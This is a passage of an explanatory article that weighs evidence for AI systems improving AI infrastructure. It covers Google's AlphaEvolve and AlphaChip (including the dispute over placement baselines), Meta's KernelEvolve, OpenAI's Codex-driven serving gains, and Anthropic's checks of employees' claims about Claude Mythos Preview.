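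Although the paper calls these eight production kernels, they aren't Gemini's own. The tasks come from the benchmark *JAXBench* (Reddi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which took the expert versions from a public library and the operations from public models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Google has released MaxKernel as open-source software, but Wang and colleagues don't report using any of its kernels to train or run Gemini. Google's *MaxKernel*, a post on the company's developer forum, mentions a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), but that change fixes crashes in an attention kernel and doesn't make the kernel faster.

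A search like this can try only as many candidates as its evaluator can score in the time available. Researchers at Google, the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere designed DuoDiscover, a framework from October 2026, to ease this bottleneck by combining quick, rough tests with slow, accurate ones. In *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe adapting it to design prefetchers, which predict what data a program will need and load it in advance. One full test of a prefetcher takes more than a day.

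In their version, the agents write the quick tests themselves. Over about 13 days, they screened an estimated 19,800 designs with them, tried 1,521 of those on a larger set, and ran the full test on only 22. The best design let a simulated processor complete 9.2% more instructions per clock cycle than the baseline, compared with 3.5% for the winner of a competition between human designers.

Quick tests can mislead, however. When Kon and colleagues compared eight published designs, shorter simulations ranked them in much the same order as full ones, but simulating fewer programs changed which design came first. Their results come from a simulated server processor, and they don't report putting the design into a chip. They also don't mention any production use of what the original DuoDiscover found, so those findings don't yet add to the evidence of savings in Gemini's training.

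Google did accept two of the optimizations from another recent search. InfoQ's *Google Optimizes Agent Development Kit's 200K-line Python Codebase Overnight* (2026) reports that the model Gemini 4 Argon worked unattended for 11 hours on a Google toolkit for building AI agents. One optimization cut the overhead of preparing long sessions by about 40%, and the other cut the time to load the package from scratch by 21%. This toolkit is separate from the code that trains and serves Gemini, and both percentages refer to small parts of what an agent does.

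### In what sense Gemini improves itself

Google DeepMind describes the tiling result as a "novel instance" of Gemini optimizing its own training. This is fair, because Gemini models proposed the edits and Google now trains Gemini models with the resulting code. The benefit was that later models were cheaper to train, and the models that proposed the edits didn't become more capable.

For this to become a feedback loop, Google would have to use the savings to train a better model, and that model would have to find further savings. But a model trained with 1% more computing power would hardly differ from one trained without it, and further improvements to the kernel could save at most about 4% of the original training time. If each round of improvements saved half as much as the one before, a first saving of 1% would lead to a total of only about 2%, however many rounds followed. The loop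 could keep going only if better models kept finding new places to save computing power.

Besides making training cheaper, AlphaEvolve could improve Gemini's abilities directly. Google DeepMind proposed training future Gemini models to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves through search, so that they would start out as better programmers. This was still a plan in May 2025. The company called the gains so far "moderate" and said that the feedback loops took months.

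A year later, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a "core component" of its infrastructure but gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. More capable Gemini models have come out since, and at least one can write whole kernels. Google hasn't said whether they have made Gemini's training any cheaper than AlphaEvolve's first tiling rule did.

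## AI-designed circuits and layouts in Google's chips

Google has also used AI to design the chips that its kernels run on. AlphaEvolve edited an arithmetic circuit for a new TPU, and an older system, AlphaChip, laid out parts of several TPU generations. A better chip helps every program that runs on it, but the benefit comes slowly because designing a chip often takes years.

### Removing bits from an arithmetic circuit

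Engineers describe a modern chip's circuits in a language such as Verilog, which looks like program code but specifies which values the chip stores and how it computes new ones at each tick of its clock. A *synthesis tool* translates the description into logic gates and simplifies them. Other tools then decide where the gates go and how wires connect them. Google DeepMind reports that skilled engineers spend months rewriting such descriptions to make a chip smaller, faster or more power-efficient.

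AlphaEvolve searched for ways to reduce the area and power consumption of a circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. Engineers had already heavily optimized the starting code, but AlphaEvolve found a simple edit that removed some unnecessary bits.

Google DeepMind doesn't print the code, but an invented example shows how such bits can arise. Suppose a circuit multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products. An 8-bit number is at most 255, so each product is at most 65,025 and the sum is at most 260,100. Eighteen bits can hold any number up to 262,143, so they are enough. If an engineer allowed 20 bits to be safe, the top two would always be zero, and their gates and wires would take up space without affecting any result. Even a tiny saving can matter because a matrix unit contains many copies of the same small circuit.

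An error in a chip is much worse than an error in a program because nobody can patch finished silicon. The new description therefore has to give the same output as the old one for every possible input. A computer can try all 65,536 combinations of two 8-bit inputs, but two 32-bit inputs have about 18 quintillion, so engineers often use *formal equivalence checking*, in which software treats both descriptions as logical formulas and tries to prove that no input makes them differ. Google DeepMind mentions only "robust verification methods" and doesn't say whether they included a formal proof. Google's TPU designers also confirmed that the edit was correct, which was easier because AlphaEvolve had written it in the language they normally use. Google then included the edit in an upcoming TPU.

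### What the synthesis tools found

According to the white paper, synthesis tools later detected the same redundancy independently. In the invented example, such a tool could detect that the top two bits are always zero and omit their gates, so the finished chip would be the same whether or not anyone had corrected the description.

AlphaEvolve's edit therefore probably did not change the chip's final area or power. It still gave the engineers cleaner code and an earlier, more accurate estimate of the circuit's size. It also showed that a language model could safely edit a real hardware description.

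Other developers could check for such overlap by running the old and new descriptions through all the usual tools and comparing the finished circuits. Comparing only the descriptions credits the AI system with savings that the tools would have made anyway. The timing of the Gemini kernel avoided this problem automatically, because both versions had to go through the compiler before they could run on a TPU.

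Google's shorter accounts don't mention that synthesis tools found the same edit independently. The Google DeepMind announcement from the same week describes the edit and its verification. Google Cloud's later offer to customers says AlphaEvolve "accelerated the design" of new TPUs by finding "more efficient arithmetic circuits". The white paper had described one circuit and said only that the approach could shorten the time to market. Google may have found more circuits in between, but the offer doesn't describe any.

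### A counterintuitive circuit

A more impressive result may have followed. In Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, chief scientist Jeff Dean said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs.

This is probably a different circuit, because removing unused bits isn't counterintuitive. If so, it could be much better evidence of AlphaEvolve's contribution. Synthesis tools are good at simplifying the logic they are given but usually keep its overall structure, and experts might not have tried a design that surprises them.

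However, Dean doesn't say what the circuit computes, what design it replaced or how much area or power it saves. It's also unclear whether Google checked what the ordinary tools would have produced from the old design. The chip that contains the circuit is uncertain too, since Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts four new TPU systems in a single year. According to the update, AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for optimizing TPU designs, so Google's engineers presumably find it worth using, but the update doesn't include the number of edits they have accepted.

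### How AlphaChip places blocks

AlphaChip is several years older than AlphaEvolve and doesn't use a language model. It works on a later step in chip design, deciding where to place large ready-made blocks called *macros*, many of which are memories. A section of a chip typically contains some macros and thousands to millions of tiny *standard cells* that perform the logic. Placing connected parts close together keeps the wires short, so signals arrive sooner and use less power, but placing them too close leaves no room for the wires.

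AlphaChip learns to do this by reinforcement learning. A neural network places the macros on a grid one at a time, and another program then positions the standard cells in clusters. The system scores the result with a *proxy cost*, which combines estimates of wire length, density and wiring congestion, and the network learns to minimize it. The system uses estimates because completing the whole design after every attempt to get the true figures would take too long.

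The network receives a score only after placing the last macro, so it needs a great many attempts. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip for this inefficiency. Google's remedy is to *pre-train* the network on other chip blocks before it starts on a new one.

In June 2021, the Google team reported in *Nature* that its method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat human ones on all key measures. An earlier version of the paper, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes three baselines: layouts that a production team had refined over several weeks with feedback from commercial software, an academic placement program called RePlAce, and *simulated annealing*. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the ones that improve it. Early on, it also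 keeps some that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium (the newest TPU at the time) and 7 in its Axion processors. It adds that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation.

### The dispute over the baselines

The critics mainly argued that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. In 2022, a study inside Google found that properly implemented simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip. A team at the University of California, San Diego, then tested AlphaChip on other chip designs and presented the results in March 2023 (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*). *Communications of the ACM* reported the team's finding that Google's technology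 didn't perform as claimed.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined the two studies in a critique whose final version appeared in November 2024. He concluded that AlphaChip was slower than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and produced worse layouts (quoted in Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*).

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had tested a weakened version of their method. The team hadn't pre-trained the network, although on one public processor design a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in 6. It had also collected practice attempts with 26 parallel processes instead of Google's 512, stopped training too early, and tested on 45- and 12-nanometer designs, while Google's were all below 7 nanometers. A Google committee had found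 that the internal study's experiments didn't support its conclusions.

Goldie and colleagues' best evidence against the criticism that their baselines were weak is a blind comparison from May 2020. Google's engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final quality without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. But the study was internal, and Goldie and colleagues say the vendors' license terms forbid a public comparison, so outsiders can't check the results or learn which commercial tools were tested.

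### The second round of tests

The San Diego team reran its experiments to address most of the objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised 2025), which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025, reports the results. This time the team started from a network that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in August 2024. It used 256 processes to collect training data and twice the recommended number of training rounds, and it added 7-nanometer designs.

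To check that they were running AlphaChip properly, Cheng and colleagues tried it on the one 7-nanometer test design that Google has published. Their AlphaChip run reached a proxy cost of 0.761, compared with 0.787 for Google's reference run (lower is better). Their simulated annealing reached 0.750.

The main comparison covered three processor designs, each in three manufacturing technologies, and used commercial software to complete the wiring. The table shows how many of the nine tests AlphaChip did better in than each alternative. The timing shortfall is the total amount by which signals arrive too late.

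| Alternative | AlphaChip had shorter wires | AlphaChip had a smaller timing shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Commercial tool (Cadence) | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Human experts | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

These counts come from the detailed results. In their text, Cheng and colleagues report six timing wins for AlphaChip over annealing, one more than those results show. Either way, the two are fairly close on timing, and the case against AlphaChip depends more on its comparisons with the people and the commercial tool.

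It also rests on how much computing or working time each method needs. For one large processor design, Cheng and colleagues estimated that AlphaChip needed about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing 900 and the commercial tool fewer than 3. The human experts took less than 12 hours per design.

Goldie and colleagues had objected that it was unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software that was released years later and might have borrowed from it. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested three versions of the Cadence tool on one of the 7-nanometer designs. The 2019 version, which predates Google's first paper, produced wires about 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, but its timing was somewhat worse.

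The new tests supported Google on some points. The team's earlier study had suggested that AlphaChip owed part of its success to a rough starting layout from commercial software, which had improved wire length by up to 10%. The team no longer found this benefit with the newer version of the code. Pre-training was also essential on the largest design, which had 532 macros, because an untrained network never learned to place them. On the smaller designs, however, the untrained network learned about as fast as the pre-trained one. On the largest design, annealing still produced wires 12% shorter than the pre-trained AlphaChip's, and it took 10 hours instead of 189.

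One reason for AlphaChip's poor showing may be the proxy cost. Among 30 good layouts of one design, Cheng and colleagues found almost no relationship between a layout's rank by proxy cost and its rank by timing (a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Goldie and colleagues had already responded to a similar finding by pointing out that AI systems often learn from imperfect signals, as language models do when they predict the next word. That is true, but a chip designer still needs the layout to be good on the final measures. The weak correlation also means that annealing's wins on proxy cost, in six of the nine tests, count for less than the wire lengths and timing in the table.

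### Nature's review and where the dispute stands

In September 2023, *Nature* added an editor's note saying that it was investigating the paper, and withdrew a commentary it had published with the paper. It finished its review in April 2024 and removed the note that September. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as telling them there was "little that actually needs correcting", but *Nature* did publish an addendum. According to *AlphaChip (controversy)*, the addendum disclosed the use of position data from commercial design software. This data is the starting layout that later turned out not to help.

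The review cleared the paper but couldn't settle how AlphaChip compares with the best alternatives, because the most thorough public tests came later. Both sides also have personal interests in the dispute, so those interests don't settle it either. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own work. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Goldie and colleagues say he didn't disclose his part in writing the internal Google study he cited as evidence. Andrew Kahng of the San Diego team co-developed RePlAce, one of the programs Google claimed to have beaten.

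The critics now have the better evidence on public designs. They answered the main technical objections, published their code and data, and had outside researchers reproduce their annealing results. Cheng and colleagues report that, as of November 2025, nobody outside Google had published a successful reproduction of the claims in *Nature*. Google's replication came from another team at the company. Goldie and colleagues published their reply a year before the final version of the new tests, so it doesn't address them.

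AlphaChip could still be better on Google's own chips. The released network was trained on TPU blocks, which may differ a lot from the public processors, and the blind comparison used TPU blocks too. The San Diego team also left out a newer method that Google recommends for placing standard cells, because it wanted to test the method described in *Nature*. Google could resolve much of the uncertainty by running its best version on the public designs. The chip-design researcher Patrick Madden told Communications of the ACM that if the results were as good as Google claims, "we would all be astonished".

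### What use in a finished chip can show

In a 2023 statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, Goldie and Mirhoseini argued that manufacturing a layout validates it far more than almost any paper does. This is convincing evidence that the layouts work. TPUs are a multibillion-dollar project, and Goldie and colleagues say it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the usual measures. Google is unlikely to have knowingly put bad layouts into its chips to protect a research paper.

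But the TPU team could have had good reasons to use AlphaChip even if its layouts were no better than the alternatives. A layout of equal quality would still be useful if it took hours of computing instead of weeks of an engineer's time. The team could also run several methods on every block and keep the best result, in which case AlphaChip would be useful for the blocks where it produced the best layout, even if another method did better on average. A rising number of AlphaChip layouts would fit either of these explanations, and also the one Google prefers, that the layouts are much better than what people or other tools can produce.

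To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know how much slower or more power-hungry a TPU would be if each AlphaChip layout were replaced with the best available alternative. The difference could be large, or it could be zero, as it probably was for the first circuit AlphaEvolve edited. Google also put that edit into a TPU, even though its synthesis tools would have removed the same bits.

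## Meta's AI-written kernels

Google used AlphaEvolve on a few pieces of code that run constantly. Meta needed thousands of different kernels and had too few people who could write them.

### Too many kernels for the experts

Much of Meta's AI work is choosing which ads, posts and videos to show. *KernelEvolve* (December 2025), a paper about the system of that name, reports that Meta has more than 1,500 ad-ranking models. These models run on NVIDIA chips, AMD chips and MTIA, a chip that Meta designs itself. Engineers generally have to rewrite a kernel for each type of chip, which takes an expert two to eight weeks. A new generation of hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes much of that work obsolete.

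Chip makers supply fast kernels for common operations like matrix multiplication. But Meta's ad models also use more than 200 operations that prepare raw data, for example by sorting users' ages into bands. If a chip has no kernel for one of these, the model can't run entirely on that chip, and Meta has to prepare the data on separate servers. The extra network traffic adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a process that must finish in under 100, so even a mediocre kernel can be much better than none.

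### From a request to a kernel in production

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a blog post about the same system, describes the process from an engineer's request onward. With details from the paper, it works like this:

1. An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and a performance goal.
2. The system looks up relevant advice in a collection of more than 100 documents, which cover correctness rules, general tuning methods and the details of each chip. If a test shows that a kernel is waiting for data, for example, the system retrieves documents about the chip's memory. This matters most for MTIA, because its manuals aren't public and language models haven't learned from them. Without the documents, the models write code for ordinary graphics chips, which fails on MTIA.
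3. A language model writes candidate kernels, mostly in Triton, a programming language that works on all three types of chip. The model can be Meta's own or an outside one such as Claude 4.5 or GPT-5.
4. The system runs each candidate and an ordinary version written in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, on the same inputs. A candidate's score is PyTorch's running time divided by its own, or zero if it crashes or gives wrong results. Other tools measure where the time went.
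5. A search program decides which candidates to build on. It keeps them in a tree, in which each new kernel branches off an earlier one. A new attempt can continue its parent's approach, borrow from its siblings or start afresh if the search is stuck.
6. The search ends when it meets the goal, uses up its budget or stops making progress. Meta then uses the new kernel for the input sizes on which it was faster and keeps the old code for the rest.

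The blog post describes the correctness check as bit-for-bit, but the paper's tests allow small numerical differences. The rules also forbid a candidate from simply calling an existing library, a shortcut that would pass the correctness test.

The paper's most detailed example is a one-dimensional convolution, which slides a small filter along a user's history of events. PyTorch's standard version launches five kernels, three of which only rearrange data. In 300 steps, KernelEvolve found a version with two kernels that leaves the data in its original order. The scores in this search appear to be runs per second. PyTorch's version scores about 2,900. KernelEvolve's first drafts were slower, at about 2,000, but the scores rose to 6,889.

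### The baselines behind "up to 17 times"

*KernelEvolve* reports speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times over PyTorch, which is a much stronger baseline on some chips and inputs than on others.

| Operation | Headline speed-up | Baseline | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization, during training | 17x | PyTorch on MTIA | |
| Shortening event histories | 9.8x | PyTorch code that handles one feature at a time | 1.4x to 2x on several features when there was something to cut |
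| Sorting values into bins | 9.3x | Compiled PyTorch on an older MTIA chip | 2.3x to 3.1x on the newer MTIA chip |
| One-dimensional convolution | 6.5x and 4.7x | PyTorch's standard and faster methods on MTIA | 2.3x and 1.6x on an NVIDIA H100 |
| Two parts of Llama 3.1, a language model | 4.6x and 3.3x | PyTorch | |
| Converting IDs to table positions | 4.1x | PyTorch on the older MTIA chip, with some steps sent to the CPU | At most 1.4x on the newer chip |
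| Combining features in a ranking model | 4x | Compiled PyTorch, with two separate multiplications | Close to 1x with many features |
| Feed-forward block in a ranking model | 2.5x | Compiled PyTorch, with two separate kernels | 1.2x to 1.4x at large batch sizes |
| Searching an index | 1.25x | PyTorch | |

Many of the largest speedups come from Meta's own chip, where PyTorch had received less tuning or lacked some operations. On AMD's MI350, the convolution kernel was only 6% faster than PyTorch's faster method. Some headline speedups come from unusually favorable inputs. The 9.8x speedup for shortening event histories comes from a test in which no history needed shortening. The feed-forward block reached its peak speedup at batches of 256 or fewer, but Meta's production models use batches of 1,024.

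None of these baselines is a kernel written by an expert, so the speed-ups can't support the blog post's claim that KernelEvolve exceeds human experts. Expert-written kernels can be much harder to beat. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a single coding agent reached 0.51 times the speed of an expert-written attention kernel, and a team of agents that kept reorganizing itself reached 0.74 times its speed.

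Meta's results for whole models are better evidence of practical value. The company reports that KernelEvolve raised one ad model's inference throughput, the number of requests it handles in a given time, by more than 60% on NVIDIA chips. That model already used PyTorch's compiler and NVIDIA's libraries, so the baseline was fairly strong. Meta also reports that training throughput for an ad model rose by more than 25% on MTIA. Meta doesn't say in the blog post how many kernels produced either gain.

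Most of this computing power goes to recommendation models, so the savings contribute little to the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Making those models more efficient doesn't improve the models that write kernels, such as Claude and GPT-5. Meta does, however, have a smaller loop, in which it trains compact models on records of successful searches and uses them to write more kernels.

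### Weeks, hours and failed candidates

Both the paper and the blog post say that KernelEvolve cuts the time to develop a kernel from weeks to hours. The weeks are an estimate of how long an expert would take, and neither source describes a trial in which experts and the system did the same task. The hours cover the automated search but not the work of writing the documents or building the tests. That work is worth doing for Meta, which can reuse it for hundreds of kernels, but a company that needed only one would save much less time.

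The kernels can also be slower than PyTorch on inputs they weren't designed for. On one large input size that Meta picked at random, the convolution kernel ran at 0.63 times the speed of PyTorch's standard method and 0.49 times the speed of its faster method. On the older MTIA chip, the ID kernel was slower than PyTorch for small batches. When the event-shortening kernel had only one feature to cut, it took 0.313 milliseconds and PyTorch took 0.148, although the paper lists the speed-up as 1.0. Meta keeps the old code for such cases, which prevents a slowdown in production if its tests cover the sizes that occur there.

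Many candidate kernels don't work. *Experience Graphs* (Liao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested KernelEvolve with and without access to earlier searches, averaging three runs of about 100 candidates for each setting. Without access, 55% of candidates crashed or gave wrong results. When the system drew heavily on earlier searches, that share fell to 21%, and the system reached a 1.2x speed-up after about 5 steps instead of 51.

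### An attention kernel on AMD chips

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta and AMD prepared AMD's MI350X chip for training recommendation models. Meta had spent years tuning its code for NVIDIA's chips, and some kernels ran poorly on AMD's. One of these kernels computed attention over user histories of different lengths. Its backward pass, the part of a training step that works out how to adjust the model, took 32 milliseconds, about twice as long as on NVIDIA's B200.

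The delay came from *atomic* additions. When many threads (parallel strands of a program) add to the same number in memory, the chip has to do the additions one at a time, or some would be lost. This is especially slow on the MI350X because it consists of eight smaller chips that have to coordinate.

Meta's agent, which builds on KernelEvolve, had a library of written tuning rules called *skills*. Each skill describes a bottleneck, a fix and when the fix applies. The agent measured the kernel, found that atomic additions took most of the time, and matched this to a skill. It traced the problem to several parts of the attention calculation that shared the same data and added to the same totals. It rewrote the kernel so that each group of calculations adds up its results in fast local storage and writes the total to memory once. The time fell to 14 milliseconds, and the model's training throughput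 rose by 25%.

These figures show how much of the training time the kernel had taken up. With 25% more throughput, the same training takes 1/1.25 = 80% of the time, a saving of 20%. The kernel itself takes 18/32 = 56.25% less time. By Amdahl's law, its original share was

*f* = 0.20 / 0.5625 ≈ 0.36.

If the kernel ran once per training step, a step originally took 90 milliseconds, with 32 in the kernel and 58 elsewhere. The new kernel takes 14 milliseconds, so a step now takes 14 + 58 = 72 milliseconds and is 90/72 = 1.25 times as fast. The kernel's 36% share of the original step time is an estimate, because some operations may overlap and the 32 milliseconds may not be typical of every step.

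If the kernel had taken up only 5% of training time, the same rewrite would have cut training time by just 0.05 × 0.5625 = 2.8%. Gemini's training time fell by only 1% because its kernel's share of training time was about a seventh of this kernel's, and the percentage cut in its running time was a third as large.

The gain was also large partly because the baseline kernel ran badly on AMD's chip, which added to the time it took. Matching its speed on the B200 would have cut the kernel's time to about 16 milliseconds and the step to 74, raising throughput by 22%. Most of the 25% gain therefore came from fixing a problem that the move to AMD had created.

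### Who found the faster kernel?

People already knew about the problem and the fix. Zhang and colleagues say they first worked out tuning principles on important kernels, then wrote them down as skills for the agent. They describe the same kind of fix in a kernel that counts invalid entries in a table. In the original version, about a million threads per batch could each add to one shared count. In the new version, each block of 1,024 threads first adds up its own count, which leaves only about a thousand additions to the shared count. This made the kernel more than four times as fast at a 10% error rate.

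The agent found that the attention kernel had this problem, worked out which calculations were colliding, and adapted the fix to different code. An engineer who did this would deserve credit for a good repair, but not for discovering the method. The paper isn't entirely clear about how much the agents did and how much the team did. Its introduction lists a speed-up of up to four times from this kind of fix among the things Meta's agents help to automate, but its detailed account presents the fix as the team's own strategy.

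It makes more sense to ask what would have happened without the agent than to give it a percentage of the credit, because the result needed both the rule and someone or something to apply it. An AI system can produce a better kernel than experts would have written, or a similar one with less labor. Meta's evidence mostly supports the second possibility. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent succeeded on more than 80% of dozens of production kernels, with "near-expert performance" and about a tenth of the development time. Taken literally, "near-expert" means experts would have done slightly better.

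Saving labor can still lead to faster code if there aren't enough experts. Suppose 200 kernels need work and Meta's experts can improve 50 this year. If the agent takes over one of those 50, Meta saves a few weeks of an expert's time but gets roughly the kernel it would have had anyway. If the agent improves one of the other 150, it replaces slow code that would have stayed in use for at least another year, so the whole speed-up during that time is due to the agent.

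The attention kernel probably belonged to the first group. It took up about 36% of the model's training time and ran at half the speed it reached on NVIDIA hardware, so an engineer looking for improvements would have noticed it quickly. In Meta's most impressive example, the agent may therefore have produced the improvement only slightly sooner than an engineer would have. Its work on dozens of less important kernels may have made more of a difference than their individual speed-ups suggest.

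Zhang and colleagues don't report running the agent on the same kernels without the skills, which would show how much it depended on them. The documents about MTIA are clearly essential, since language models have no other way to learn how the chip works. Tuning advice may be less so, and too much guidance can narrow a search. When Liao and colleagues let KernelEvolve draw heavily on earlier solutions, it tried 8 combinations of strategies instead of 20, and the fastest kernel in their experiment came from a search without that help. *JustGoal* (2026) reports that an agent given only a goal beat kernels written by experts. If that holds for Meta's kernels too, later agents may need far fewer rules from people than this one had.

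## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own models' contributions

Google and Meta found most of their optimizations with purpose-built systems that combine a language model with a search program and an automatic test. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which employees use for whatever they are working on, so much of what these agents do is everyday assistance.

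### Debugging GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, which it called its first model to be "instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), staff used early versions of the model to improve the training of later ones. Codex monitored the training run, helped debug it, and built applications that let researchers compare the new model's behavior with that of older ones. It also found out why the servers rarely reused text they had already processed, and it adjusted the number of GPUs as traffic changed during the launch.

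In one case, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did per user instruction. The model came up with simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification and how often users reacted well or badly. It then ran the rules over all the session logs and wrote a report.

OpenAI gives no measured effect for any of this, and says that Codex's uses are so broad that it would be hard to list them all. Even the effect of a single use would be hard to measure. If Codex found a bug on the twelfth day of a training run, for example, OpenAI would need to know when an engineer would have found it and how much computing time would have been wasted by then. It could find out only by repeating the run without Codex, which would cost far more than the answer is worth.

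OpenAI reports in the announcement that Codex users now get answers 25% faster, and credits improvements in its infrastructure and in the software that runs the model. It doesn't say that Codex made those improvements, so the speedup can't be attributed to it. The evidence that the model helped create itself is the staff's impression that it sped up their work a great deal. They may well be right, but the announcement doesn't indicate whether they saved days or months.

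### Splitting up requests for GPT-5.5

Two months later, OpenAI published a result that can be measured on its own, about how a GPU divides work among its cores. Before GPT-5.5, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI's software split the requests on a chip into a fixed number of chunks so that large and small requests could run side by side.

Splitting every request into the same number of chunks can slow down both large and small requests. Suppose a chip has 8 cores, the software splits every request into 4 chunks, and each chunk takes 1 unit of time to start in addition to the work itself. A single large request with 80 units of work would take 21 units of time and leave half the cores idle, while splitting it into 8 chunks would take 11. If eight small requests with 8 units of work each arrived together, the software would split them into 32 chunks. Each core would process 4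 chunks that take 3 units each, for a total of 12 units, compared with 9 if the requests were left whole. Raising the fixed number would speed up the large request but make the small ones even slower.

Codex analyzed several weeks of production traffic and wrote rules that divide the work according to the requests that come in. OpenAI reports that this sped up token generation by more than 20%.

As with Gemini's kernel, the new rules replaced one identifiable piece of software, so OpenAI can run both versions on the same requests and compare them. The servers do this job so many times a day that chance variation soon averages out. Debugging a training run doesn't allow this kind of comparison or provide enough repetitions to average out chance.

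The baseline was the fixed split that OpenAI was running in production, so the improvement was a real gain. But a rule that never changes is much easier to beat than the scoring function in Google's data centers, which engineers had been refining for years, and part of the 20% reflects how crude the old rule was.

OpenAI describes the effort in one paragraph and doesn't say who noticed that the fixed split was wasteful or how the team measured the gain. "Token generation speeds" could mean how quickly text reaches one user or how much text a chip produces for all users together. If it means the first, the time to write an answer of a given length falls by 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%. The figure doesn't seem to include the time the chip needs to read the prompt.

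Engineers would probably have found the same improvement, perhaps soon. Adapting the number of chunks to the load is a standard idea in parallel computing. OpenAI also had a pressing reason to look for savings at the time, because it wanted its new model to produce each token as quickly as GPT-5.4 did, and more capable models are often slower to run. But the fixed split had stayed in place until then, even though a 20% gain is worth a lot to a company with so many users. Someone still had to go through weeks of traffic data, which is the kind of tedious work that busy engineers put off.

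### New kernels and a better draft model for GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave more figures in a July engineering post, *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). The main one is a 20% cut in the cost of serving, which came from kernel work by GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that model family. The model looked for calculations that the chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. OpenAI says it also rewrote the company's production kernels autonomously.

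OpenAI's figure is the end-to-end effect of all the kernel work for a model. It is far larger than the 1% that Google saved on Gemini's training, but Google's saving came from one rule in one kernel.

OpenAI doesn't say what it compared the new kernels with. They could have replaced kernels that experts had tuned for months, or the first working version of the code for a new model, which engineers normally tune before a launch anyway. In the second case, much of the 20% would come from routine work that GPT-5.6 Sol did instead of engineers, and the benefit would be more the engineers' time saved than the lower cost.

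The result also depended on a good deal of human work. OpenAI had trained the model specifically to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two programming languages OpenAI maintains, and had invested heavily in tools for checking that its kernels give correct results.

The other figure comes from *speculative decoding*, a way to generate text faster. A language model normally needs one full pass through its calculations for every token. With speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the large model accepts several, it has produced them in roughly the time it normally takes to produce one. In the standard form of the method, a bad draft model wastes time but doesn't change the answers, because the large model rejects predictions that don't fit.

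A better draft model gets more guesses accepted. If that raises the large model's average output from 2.6 to 3 tokens per pass, it generates about 15% more text from the same number of passes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a gain of "more than 15%" by designing and running hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. GPT-5.6 Sol also started and monitored the draft model's training, intervening when hardware failed or the training became unstable.

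Of OpenAI's measured cases, this one is the closest to AI research, because GPT-5.6 Sol was improving a language model and the work consisted largely of choosing experiments. But the research was unusually convenient, because a draft model is small, takes little compute to train, and can be judged by how much it speeds up the large model. OpenAI doesn't say how good the earlier draft model was or how much guidance its staff gave.

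The two gains are hard to combine because OpenAI doesn't say whether it measured both from the same starting point. If they were independent, and if generating tokens made up the whole cost of serving, together they would lower that cost by about 30% (0.8 × 1/1.15 ≈ 0.70). OpenAI also reports a third improvement, to the way its software distributes requests across chips, but says only that costs fell "dramatically".

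All the measured savings are in serving finished models. They help research only if OpenAI gives the freed chips to its researchers, or if the same software also speeds up training. A training speedup is quite plausible, since developers train reasoning models partly by having them generate huge numbers of attempted answers. OpenAI reports no figure for either effect.

### Claims that shrank at Anthropic

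In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic employees claimed several times that Claude Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim, and the model's system card reports that the contribution "was real, but smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". OpenAI has not published a comparable account of checking its employees' claims.

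Some claims weakened because the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, although it had seemed to discover something. Others weakened because it became less clear who deserved the credit once Anthropic looked at the project's full history.

The system card gives no examples, but the second kind could arise as follows. Suppose a model proposes a change to the training code, the change works, and the researcher using the model tells her colleagues that it had the idea. They then discover that one colleague had already suggested the change in a meeting, and that another had tried half of it and left notes in the codebase, which the model had read. The model still did useful work by finishing the job. But completing someone else's idea and coming up with a new one support quite different conclusions about how soon AI could do research without people.

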